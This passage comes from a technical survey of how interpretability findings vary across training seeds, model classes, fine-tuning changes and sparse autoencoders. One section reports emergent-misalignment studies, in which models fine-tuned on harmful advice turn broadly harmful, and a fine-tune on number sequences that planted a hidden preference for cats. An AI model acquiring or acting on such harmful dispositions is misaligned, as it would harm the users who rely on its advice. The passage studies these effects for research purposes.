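
The spread is larger outside mathematics but far below the 17 points that McCoy and colleagues found for swapped sentences, which is mildly reassuring. However, unlike HANS, none of these tests was built to separate two strategies. Three seeds can also easily miss an unusual outcome, since behaviour that appears with one in five seeds would be absent from all three runs about half the time.

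Safety can vary more. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned small models on ordinary instruction data with five seeds each. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a one-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful than its base model, but the size of the increase depended on the seed.

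*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much language models pretrained with different seeds differ in their next-token predictions. After an initial uniform phase, the predictions converged sharply, then diverged, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never reconverged. This suggests that scale reduces the differences between seeds, but the measure is an average over tokens, which common words dominate. Predictions for rare words and content words converged less reliably, so models could still differ a great deal on unusual inputs.

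### Feature attributions

A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. A gradient map uses the slope of the output with respect to each feature. Integrated gradients averages these slopes along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input, and multiplies each average by that feature's change from the baseline. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders.

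All three depend only on the function the network computes, so a symmetry of the weights cannot change them. If two models give an input the same label but different attributions, their functions must differ somewhere, perhaps in their confidence or on other inputs.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, measured how much of this comes from the seed. They used three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms) and two image datasets (Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each setting they trained 100 networks, varying the initial weights, the data order, which units were randomly dropped during training (dropout), or all three. Among the networks with nearly the best accuracy, they took pairs that predicted the same class for an input and measured how much their most important features overlapped,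 from the top 5% to the top 25%.

On the tabular data, networks with different initial weights generally had less overlap than networks that differed only in data order or dropout. The pattern held for gradient maps, integrated gradients and two other methods, but was weaker on images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because an image has more features, which makes accidental overlap more likely. But having more features can't explain a higher average overlap, because two random choices of the top 10% share a tenth of their features on average, however many features there are.

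On the tabular data, varying the initial weights usually produced the smallest Rashomon set for a given tolerance, but the networks in that set disagreed the most in both predictions and attributions. Counting good models is therefore a poor way to judge how much an explanation depends on the training run.

Spieker and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings, to measure how similarly their driving models ranked all the features. W averaged 0.32 for the boosted trees and 0.07 for the graph networks. With 32 networks, a W of 0.07 means an average rank correlation of only about 0.04 between pairs. Spieker and colleagues also report that the models agreed well on the few most important features, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9, where 0 should mean chance agreement. But their calculation appears to assume that chance agreement is one half. Models that each picked one of 45 features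 at random would then score about 0.91, because they would agree that most features were not the top one.

### Attributions across model classes

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared four kinds of tree-based model and logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets. It calculated the rank correlation between the models' SHAP scores, using only the test inputs that all five models labeled the same way (about 68%). Over 93,510 comparisons, the average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons.

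The disagreement involved features that people care about. In a dataset of criminal defendants, both models rated some defendants high-risk, but the main factor for these defendants was prior convictions in XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, and age in logistic regression. In census data, logistic regression's top three features for predicting income included sex, while XGBoost's included marital status and relationship. The relationship feature includes the values "husband" and "wife", so the two models may have been using much the same information from different features.

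A smaller comparison added neural networks.

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Neural and linear | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the model class, not the randomness of training, determines the explanation. The table does not support this for neural networks, because their attributions agree with each other only slightly more than with those of other classes. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this complicates the account.

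The main evidence against a role for randomness is that XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. However, the study used XGBoost's default settings, which involve no random sampling, so the seeds probably produced identical models. Part of the gap between trees and logistic regression may also come from the study's use of a different SHAP algorithm for each. In a check on five datasets, the gap fell from 0.261 to 0.078 with LIME, which treats every model alike by fitting a linear approximation around the input. Logistic regression was also 3.5 percentage points less accurate on average than XGBoost, so even the largest tolerance that Apicella and colleagues considered, 3 points, would have excluded it.

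### What a model used and what a task needs

An attribution can support two claims. One is that this model used a feature, meaning that changing the feature would change the model's output. The other is that the feature matters for the task, meaning that any good model would have to use it.

In the two-feature example, the models with d = 0 and d = 1 both predict 1 when both features are 1. A gradient map attributes the prediction entirely to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second. Both attributions are correct, because each model ignores the other feature. Their disagreement shows only that, at a tolerance of 0.02, a model can be good without using x₁. Similarly, a defendant scored by XGBoost can learn that prior convictions raised the score, even if another model would have relied on age. But the defendant can't conclude that prior convictions are the reason people like them are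 high-risk.

To refute the claim about one model, we have to show that the method fails on that model. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of x and 1, and x is 2. The gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the general criticism that gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, when people usually want to know the effect of removing something. It also criticises SHAP when it replaces missing features with values that create inputs unlike any in training. The paper proposes testing an attribution by using it to predict the effect of a change, then making that change, which must be of a kind the model was trained to handle.

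A method can fail this test even when all the models agree. One version of SHAP fills in hidden features with values that are likely given the revealed ones. If x₂ is 1, x₁ is very likely to be 1 too, so this version gives x₂ a score of 0.495 in the model that ignores it, and gives x₁ 0.505. The scores are reversed for the model that uses only x₂. The two attributions are nearly equal, but each gives about half the credit to a feature that the model does not use.

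### Ways to deal with disagreement

**Reporting a range** addresses the claim about the task directly. If a feature is important in every good model, the lower end of its range will be well above zero. In the two-feature example with a tolerance of 0.02, the weight on x₁ could be anything from 0 to 2, which is accurate but not very informative. The range also depends on the tolerance, and with neural networks it covers only the models that somebody has trained, so it may be too narrow. Reporting a range also takes many training runs. When Apicella and colleagues estimated the share of models within the tolerance from pools of different sizes, the typical standard error was 0.097 with 10 models and still 0.032 with 100.

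Thackshanaramana proposes a summary that takes less compute, the average rank correlation between several models' attributions for one input. When four models had an average above 0.7, a fifth agreed with them 89.2% of the time. When the average was below 0.5, the fifth agreed 34.1% of the time. The thresholds come from the same data as these results, so they may work less well on other data.

**Averaging** produces a single explanation. For gradient maps, integrated gradients and SHAP, the average attribution equals the attribution of a combined model that averages the individual outputs. The average is therefore a good explanation if people use the combined model, which requires running every model for each prediction. If they use only one of the models, the average can mislead. For example, averaging the models with d = 0 and d = 1 gives both features equal credit, which is wrong for either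 model. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation alongside any average.

**Keeping only the parts of a ranking on which every model agrees** avoids this error. Thackshanaramana describes an earlier proposal to do this. In the study's worked example of a defendant, XGBoost ranks prior convictions first, then age, charge degree, juvenile felonies and sex. Logistic regression ranks age first, then prior convictions, sex, charge degree and race. Both put prior convictions and age above charge degree and sex, so we can keep that ordering, but we can't say which of the top two matters more. Every statement we keep is true of each model's ranking, but adding models can only remove statements. In 8% of Thackshanaramana's comparisons, the two models had none of their top three features in common.

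Constraining training can make explanations easier to check. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained a language model, Steerling-8B, whose output is a sum of contributions from a fixed library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, plus a remainder. They also trained it on text with missing words, so that an input with a word removed resembles its training data. The explanation then has the same form in every run. They had to label over a trillion tokens with concepts, and the added components make up 4% of the parameters. They report average benchmark scores within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. A label can still be incomplete if, for example, the "sports" concept also carries information about gender.

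Madsen and colleagues present the fixed form as an answer to the problem that equally good models can have contradictory explanations. It helps show what a particular model used, but it does not make different runs use the same concepts. The two linear models in the two-feature example also share a form, a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, yet each ignores a different feature.

The runs would agree only if training favoured one of these models over the other. McCoy and colleagues suggest stronger built-in biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. In the example, adding cases where x₁ and x₂ disagree would be enough, but someone would first have to notice that the two rarely disagree in the training data.

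## Fine-tuned parameters read as a change from the pretrained ones

Anyone who has a pretrained model and a fine-tuned copy of it can subtract one set of parameters from the other:

Δ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained.

The change Δ from the pretrained parameters to the fine-tuned ones is well defined whether or not either set is a minimum. Adding Δ to the pretrained parameters gives exactly the fine-tuned model, so Δ as a whole accounts for every difference in behaviour between the two models. People usually want to claim more, for instance that Δ is what the fine-tuning data taught the model. That claim depends on where the two sets of parameters lie and how training got from one to the other.

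In the one-parameter model, pretraining stopped at 2 although the targets averaged 3. If we then fine-tune the model to convergence on targets that average 4, Δ is 2. If pretraining had converged, Δ would be 1. More pretraining would therefore have produced half of the change.

### What a shared start settles

Two networks trained from different random weights can have similar units in different orders, so subtracting their weights means little until the units are matched. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with their units in the same order, and the units seem to stay in that order. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) applied the matching method of Git Re-Basin within each attention head of fine-tuned BERT models, and the best match the method found left every unit where it was.

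Rescaling is still possible. In the model f(x) = abx, moving from (1, 1) to (2, ½) gives a Δ of (1, −½) and no change in behaviour. (In low-rank fine-tuning, Δ is the product BA, so the choice of factors does not affect it.)

Where a run ends also depends on the step size and on when we stop, even if the start and the data are the same. Suppose the pretrained parameter is 1.5 and the fine-tuning loss is the earlier one with two wells. With a step size of 0.1, the run converges to 0.960, so Δ is −0.540. If we stop that run after one step, Δ is −0.780. With a step size of 0.2, the first step crosses the hump between the wells and the run converges to −1.036, so Δ is −2.536.

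The seed also affects Δ. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet and measured distances between the resulting parameters. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, calculated from their distances, of the cosine of the angle between the two runs' Δs, assuming both Δs have the same length.

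| Fine-tuning data | Two fine-tuned runs | Fine-tuned run and its start | Two runs from random weights | Implied cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 237 | 255 | 0.64 |
| Clip art | 178 | 157 | 822 | 0.36 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 195 | 777 | 0.37 |
| Photographs | 193 | 165 | 815 | 0.31 |

The fine-tuned runs are much closer together than runs from random weights, except on the X-rays, where the difference is small. But on the other three datasets, the fine-tuned runs are slightly farther from each other than from the pretrained model. If each Δ is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to the run, and all these parts are at right angles, the cosine between two runs' Δs is the shared part's fraction of the squared length. By this estimate, about two thirds of Δ's squared length on those three datasets depends on the seed.

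Much of that part may have little effect on behaviour. Neyshabur and colleagues found that two fine-tuned runs made similar mistakes and had internal features far more alike than those of two runs trained from random weights.

### Straight paths between fine-tuned models

Theus and colleagues' test, which follows the loss along the straight line between two sets of parameters, also applies to fine-tuned models. Neyshabur and colleagues found no drop in test performance along this line between two fine-tuned models, and some models on the line did slightly better than either end. Performance dropped clearly between two models trained from random weights, even when both started from the same ones. They conclude that pretraining leads fine-tuning into a single flat basin.

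Juneja and colleagues found counterexamples in text classification. From McCoy and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT, they took the five best and the five worst on the unusual word-overlap pairs in HANS. The loss on ordinary MNLI examples rose between a good model and a bad one, but there was no such barrier between two good models or two bad ones.

To sort all the models into groups, Juneja and colleagues needed a stricter measure than barrier height, which compares the loss on the line only with the loss at its ends. They used the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line. If the loss is 1 at both ends, 0 at the quarter points and 0.9 in the middle, the barrier height is zero, but the convexity gap is 0.9 because the loss rises by that much between the quarter points. Grouping models by this gap gave two clusters on MNLI. Models in the larger cluster tended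 to use sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Cluster membership predicted HANS accuracy much better than sharpness did. The researchers found similar clusters among models fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions.

It is not clear why the results for images and text differ. Juneja and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may rely on local textures, whereas sentence structure involves the whole sentence, but they did not test this.

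The midpoint between two fine-tuned models is the pretrained model plus the average of their Δs. If the two models belong to different clusters, the midpoint can perform worse than either, even though both were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data.

### Why runs stay where they are

Juneja and colleagues also asked whether the models that rely on word overlap just needed more training. On the duplicate-question data, models near the edge of their cluster drifted towards the other cluster as training continued, while those near the centre moved further in. They conclude that the clusters are distinct local minima that trap training runs.

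A barrier on a straight line is not enough to establish that, because a curved path of low loss may go around it. Di Carlo and colleagues did find such paths between image classifiers, and their explanation for why runs don't follow them would apply with or without a barrier. It uses a valley with the loss

V(x, y) = ½ g(y)x²,

where y is the position along the valley and g(y) is the curvature across it. The floor, x = 0, has zero loss everywhere. Batch noise of strength T keeps x moving, with an average square of T/g(y). The average force along the valley is then

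−½ g′(y) · T/g(y),

which points towards lower curvature. (The formula in the paper lacks the ½, which doesn't affect the direction.) Over a long time, the probability of finding the run at y is proportional to 1/√g(y). If the curvature in the middle of the valley is four times that at the ends, the middle is half as likely. With 100 such steep directions instead of one, it is less likely by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. A run could cross, but it almost never would.

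In another experiment, Di Carlo and colleagues trained one network for k epochs, then continued it as two runs with different data orders. As k increased, the loss barrier between the final models fell quickly, but the rise in curvature between them persisted for larger k. Fine-tuned models also start from the same parameters, so two of them may have no loss barrier between them but still be separated by a region of higher curvature. This is an extrapolation because the image classifiers in the experiment were trained from scratch and saw the same dataset before and after the split.

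### Low-rank fine-tuning and its global minimum

For low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), there is a theorem about global minima. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, consider a change X = BA to a weight matrix, with all other parameters frozen. With weight decay of strength λ on the factors, training minimises

L(X) + λ‖X‖∗

over all X of rank at most r. L is the average loss on the fine-tuning examples, and ‖X‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of X, which measure its size in different directions. The theorem makes four assumptions:

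- Without the limit on rank, this penalised loss has a global minimum X∗ of some rank r∗, and r is at least r∗.
- For changes of rank at most r within a distance D of X∗, the loss curves upward towards X∗ with a strength of at least α, which is positive.
- In the same region, the curvature in certain low-rank directions is at most a finite β.
- Training ends within D of X∗, at a stationary point with no negative curvature.

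If 2α > β, the end point is a global minimum. Otherwise it is either a global minimum or a bad solution that uses all r directions, with its smallest singular value at least 2α/β times its r∗-th largest. A bad solution is also far from X∗. Kim and colleagues say that training then "fails loudly", because the change is visibly large and high-rank.

How easy a bad solution is to notice depends on the rank. α and β were estimated for RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, fine-tuned to classify sentiment. At rank 8, β was 8.0 times α, so the smallest singular value of a bad solution must be at least a quarter of the r∗-th. At rank 32, the ratio was 321 and the threshold falls to 0.6%, and a singular value that small would be easy to overlook. At rank 64, α was negative, so the theorem no longer applies. The estimates came from 1,000 random samples, which can miss the places where the curvature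 is lowest, so the true α may be smaller.

The assumption that the minimum is low-rank depends on weight decay. In full fine-tuning on the same task, the highest rank of any matrix's change was 749 with no weight decay, 107 with λ = 0.001 and 3 with λ = 0.01.

Kim and colleagues argue that training will probably avoid the bad solutions because LoRA starts with one factor at zero, which makes the initial change zero. In their tests, standard initializations led to a small, low-rank solution with good test accuracy, while a large random one led to a large, full-rank solution with poor accuracy. They also show that ‖X∗‖∗ is at most the pretrained model's loss on the new task divided by λ, so X∗ can't be arbitrarily far from the start. But this bound can extend well beyond the distance of 5 within which they estimated α and β. For example, a two-way classifier that starts by guessing has a loss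 of 0.69, so with λ = 0.01 the bound is 69.

If all the assumptions hold, the result is stronger than the title suggests. The proof shows that a good end point equals X∗, so every successful run on the same data would produce the same Δ, whatever its seed, which would make Δ much easier to interpret. But the result requires convergence, and many fine-tuning runs last only a few epochs. It also requires weight decay to act as a penalty in the loss, as it does with SGD but not with AdamW, a common optimiser that shrinks the weights in a separate step.

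Even an exact global minimum X∗ is only the best penalised low-rank change to the chosen matrices for one pretrained model and one set of fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuned model's behaviour on other inputs still depends on the pretrained weights. In the two-feature example where the features always agree, the smallest change that fits the data takes one model from (0.6, −0.2) to (0.9, 0.1) and another from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Both then have zero loss on the fine-tuning data, but on an input where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the first predicts 0.8 and the second predicts 0.

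### Adding and subtracting changes

Task arithmetic treats Δs as reusable parts. To combine two skills, one adds the Δs of two fine-tuned models to the pretrained parameters. To remove a behaviour, one fine-tunes a copy to have more of it and subtracts that copy's Δ. This would work perfectly if the network were linear in its parameters, because then

f(θ + Δ₁ + Δ₂) = f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·Δ₁ + ∇f(θ)·Δ₂.

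In a real network, the two changes can interact. Take f(x) = abx at (a, b) = (1, 1), with Δ₁ = (1, 0) and Δ₂ = (0, 1). Adding either change alone raises the output for x = 1 from 1 to 2. If their effects were additive, adding both would give 3, but the output at (2, 2) is 4. Subtracting both would give −1, but the output at (0, 0) is 0.

The straight-path tests support averaging more than adding. The line between two fine-tuned models contains only weighted averages of Δ₁ and Δ₂. Their sum lies twice as far from the pretrained model as the midpoint does, so a path without barriers doesn't show that the sum will work. The sum is more likely to work when the changes are small and affect different inputs or different parts of the network.

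Moving a Δ to another pretrained model is harder. At (2, ½), which computes the same function as (1, 1), adding Δ₁ = (1, 0) raises the output to 1.5 instead of 2. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) attempts this on real networks by reordering the units of one model to match a second, then transferring the course of the first model's training. The transferred parameters did better than guessing and made further training faster. After that training, they were in nearly the same basin as a model fine-tuned as usual from the second starting point. They also took on the second starting point's better generalisation when the first generalised poorly. This suggests that some of what people attribute to a Δ comes from the model they add it to.

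### Directions and traces that recur

Researchers also look for features shared by several Δs. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports that a 2025 study found similar directions in the activations (internal values) of independently fine-tuned models, and that a direction from one model could suppress the behaviour in another. Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the models also share components.

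Researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each model, they subtracted its average activations on 50 aligned responses from those on 50 misaligned ones to get a direction. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations in that direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, three ranked in the top five for all three models. This much overlap would almost never happen by chance, although some heads might rank highly after any fine-tuning.

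Haseeb and Tahir then did the reverse, replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs. The table gives the share of misaligned responses among the 144 responses to nine prompts in each condition. The last row is the average over ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Condition | Medical | Finance | Sports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
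| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

This is good evidence that the heads help produce the behaviour, but the evidence is weaker for the medical model, where the advantage over random heads was 10.6 points (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2). Copying the three shared heads between fine-tuned models restored 59% to 119% of their effect on the model's preference between fixed responses. But the medical model wrote all those responses, and all three directions came from the same texts, which may partly explain why the directions are similar. A head's output also depends on earlier layers, so the experiment does not show that the behaviour comes from those heads' part of Δ.

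*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that needs no examples of the behaviour. The researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated texts, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens, and average the differences. They then translate the average into words, or add it to the model's activations as it writes. They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". An AI agent given these results identified the general aim of fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better.

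Such a trace shows that something in Δ acts on almost every input, but not that this is the main thing the model learned. When the researchers removed the trace, performance fell on the fine-tuning data and improved on unrelated data, which suggests overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, so its strength depends partly on how uniform the training data are. In some cases, the model trained on mixed data also learned its intended behaviour less well.

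### From what the change does to what the data taught

If replacing part of Δ removes a behaviour, that part helps produce the behaviour in this model. To claim that the fine-tuning data caused the behaviour, we also have to know what Δ would have been if we had fine-tuned on other data, or on the same data again.

McCoy and colleagues' models show how the second condition can fail. In the worst run, Δ produces a model that always uses the word-overlap shortcut on sentences with swapped subject and object. Another run on the same examples avoids it most of the time. The data allowed the shortcut and perhaps encouraged it, but whether the model used it also depended on the seed. Juneja and colleagues' drifting models show that shortcut use can also depend on when training stops.

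The recurring features have not yet passed this test. The 33 models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* include one for each combination of base model and task, so no two differ only in their seed. Haseeb and Tahir used seed 0 for all three fine-tunes, so their shared heads recur across different kinds of harmful advice but might not recur across seeds, as they acknowledge. If the seed also set the initial LoRA factors, all three runs started from the same ones. With one factor at zero, the first update changes only that factor, so the change to each weight matrix can at first act only through the 32 random directions in the other. Sharing those directions could make the three Δs more alike than the data alone would.

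Haseeb and Tahir also tested the effect of different training data by fine-tuning a fourth model on harmless medical advice. Replacing the medical model's five heads barely changed the harmless model's preferences (from −0.151 to −0.147), which makes it less likely that these heads matter for any model trained on medical text. It would be more informative to rank the harmless model's heads too and see whether the same three rank highest.

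The comparison is easy when there is very little fine-tuning data. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) fine-tuned the language model Phi-3 on one invented statement at a time and measured the change in loss on others. The effects depended strongly on shared words and only weakly on meaning. Training on statements of the form "an A is a B" and "all Bs have a C" barely changed the probability of "an A has a C". By this measure, a model can learn much less from a sentence than a reader would.

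The change in parameters can also reflect something that a reader of the training data would not notice. One of the 33 models was fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers, yet it came to favour cats, and "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the top ten tokens in its trace. Someone who read the trace as a description of the training data would wrongly expect the data to include texts about cats.

For a larger dataset, one would train with and without the suspect examples, using several seeds and saving checkpoints. In fine-tuning tests, *MAGIC* accurately predicted the effect of such deletions, but with the seed fixed, so its results apply to one run at a time. Haseeb and Tahir's runs each took fewer than 400 updates on a model with three billion parameters, so repeating them with twenty seeds would take little compute.

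## Explanations of a network's internal computation

A feature attribution relates a network's output to its input and leaves out the steps in between. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out those steps, ideally as an algorithm that a person can follow. Researchers look for circuits, which are groups of connected units that carry out a particular task. Many language models, for example, have induction heads, which are attention heads that help them continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appears in a text and "A" appears again later, an induction head attends to the token after the first "A" and raises the probability of "B".

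A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for better units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector of activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder uses similar features to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead of the activations.

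These explanations can fail to be unique for three reasons:

- Training with another seed gives another network, which may work differently.
- Researchers train the autoencoder or the decomposition on a non-convex loss too, so two runs on the same network can find different features.
- Even for one fixed network and an exhaustive search, several explanations may pass the same tests.

### Different networks for the same task

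Networks can learn different algorithms for the same task, even one as simple as adding hours on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on this task and found that small changes to the settings or the initial parameters could change which algorithm a network learned from the same data.

Two of the algorithms place each number on a circle, with a at the angle wa. On a 12-hour clock, w is a twelfth of a full turn. The clock algorithm adds the angles of a and b, which requires multiplying coordinates:

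cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, which requires only addition. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

so it lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock and that of 7 and 9 towards 8 o'clock, at the other end of the same line. Both sums are 4 on the clock. But 5 and 11, which also add up to 4, are opposite each other. Their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every such line, so the network needs other information to add them. A correct explanation of a clock network would therefore be wrong about a pizza network, even if both always gave the right answer.

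For language models, we first have to decide what counts as the same circuit in two networks. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) suggests five ways two components might correspond. They might do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space.

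Trott tested depth and timing on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. The experiment covered nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all with the same training data. It looked for heads that attend to the previous token. If A(i, j) is the attention that a head pays from token i to token j, the head's score on a sentence of n tokens is

(1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n.

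In all 36 models, the highest score began to rise after roughly 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variance. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The location of the heads was less consistent. In the smallest models, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

This difference in layers is not just a reordering of units, because no general symmetry moves a head from one layer to another.

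For models of the same size trained from different seeds, the curves had an average correlation of 0.99. Their timing therefore agrees, but correlation ignores differences in the curves' height. The highest score also shows only that some head in each model has this attention pattern. Trott did not test what these heads contribute to the models' predictions, so the results do not show that they do the same job.

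*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026) reviews similar findings. In one study, the heads that did most to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words were in different layers depending on the seed. In another, the general mechanisms stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes, while the components involved changed considerably. The claim that some head attends to the previous token after 2 billion tokens of training may therefore be true of many models, even though the claim that head 5 in layer 3 does so is about one model. But the paper also cites cases where even the general mechanism varied between runs, so the more general claim may not hold for every seed.

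### Features that change with the autoencoder's seed

Suppose the network is fixed and only the tool changes. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector h by Dz, where the columns of D are the features and z says how strongly each one is active. A common loss is

‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|,

where the second term encourages most of the zᵢ to be zero. Training adjusts both D and the encoder that computes z, and the loss multiplies the two together, so it is non-convex for the same reason as the loss of the network f(x) = abx. The features that someone reports are therefore the final parameters of another training run.

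*Understanding AI from the Inside*, citing Paulo and Belrose, reports that often fewer than half of the features recur when the autoencoder is retrained with another seed. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary much more. Broader groups of related features may also be more stable than single features. This is a problem for anyone looking for a feature for a rare and dangerous behaviour, because it would be among the less stable ones.

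More training would not necessarily fix this. If the activations are sparse sums of features from some true dictionary, we can recover that dictionary when its directions are close enough to perpendicular, but when they aren't, the same activation can have several sparse descriptions. For example, four features in a plane could point east, north, north-east and south-east. The activation (2, 1) is then 2 units of east plus 1 of north, but it is also 2.12 units of north-east plus 0.71 of south-east. Both descriptions are exact and use two features.

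*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes fine-tuning the language model together with the autoencoder, while keeping the features perpendicular, as a possible remedy. This can make the description unique, but it then describes the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

### Consistency of parameter decompositions

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

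W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ,

where v_c picks out a direction in the layer's input and u_c is the direction that the piece adds to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so this equation alone allows endless decompositions. Two further requirements narrow the choice. Only a few pieces should matter for any given input, and removing any combination of the others should leave the network's output almost unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage.

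Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and compared decompositions from different seeds. For each vector in one decomposition, they found the highest cosine similarity to any vector in the other, then averaged these values. They did the same for transcoders, some trained to reproduce each layer's activations and others to reproduce the whole network's output. Cross-layer transcoders have features that can contribute to several later layers.

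| What they compared across seeds | Average best cosine |
| --- | --- |
| Transcoders, trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.61 |
| Transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Parameter decomposition, input vectors v | 0.52 |
| Parameter decomposition, output vectors u | 0.48 |
| Parameter decomposition, whole pieces uvᵀ | 0.28 |
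| Whole pieces before training the decomposition | 0.01 |

The whole pieces are much less consistent than their parts, mostly because the cosine between two pieces is the product of the cosines between their input vectors and their output vectors. Here, that product is 0.52 × 0.48, or about 0.25. The decompositions are far more alike than random ones, but they are not the same.

The transcoders' consistency across seeds fell from 0.81 to 0.44 when they were trained on the final output instead of activations. The transcoders trained on activations were more consistent than parameter decomposition, but they reproduced the network's output less well at the same sparsity.

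Part of that advantage may come from training on the final output, so Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the decomposition with transcoders trained that way. When each transcoder received the original network's activations, the best one raised the loss by 0.18, less than the decomposition's 0.32 to 0.42. But when errors from earlier layers could reach later ones, transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5, while the decomposition's increase stayed about the same. These transcoders had apparently learned to produce the right output from the original activations without copying what each layer does.

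The size of the tool also matters. In a transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000, which suggests that the larger one had split them. For parameter decompositions that also differed in size eightfold, the figure was only 2.7%. However, pieces from different decompositions seldom matched closely at all, which by itself would keep the second figure low.

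### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) removed both kinds of randomness. They took single networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be enumerated and counted how many passed the usual tests. They tried both of the ways researchers generally search for explanations.

In the circuit-first strategy, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs when everything else is removed. They then interpret each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation is consistent if the value it assigns to each neuron is what that neuron's gate would output given the values assigned to its inputs.

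The algorithm-first strategy starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate variables. The test is an interchange intervention. We run the network on a source input s and record the activations of the chosen neurons. Then we run it on a base input b, but replace those neurons' activations with the recorded ones. We do the same with the algorithm's variable and check whether the outputs match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which they do:

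(1/N²) Σ 1[network's output = algorithm's output], summed over all b and s,

where N is the number of possible inputs and 1[…] is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise.

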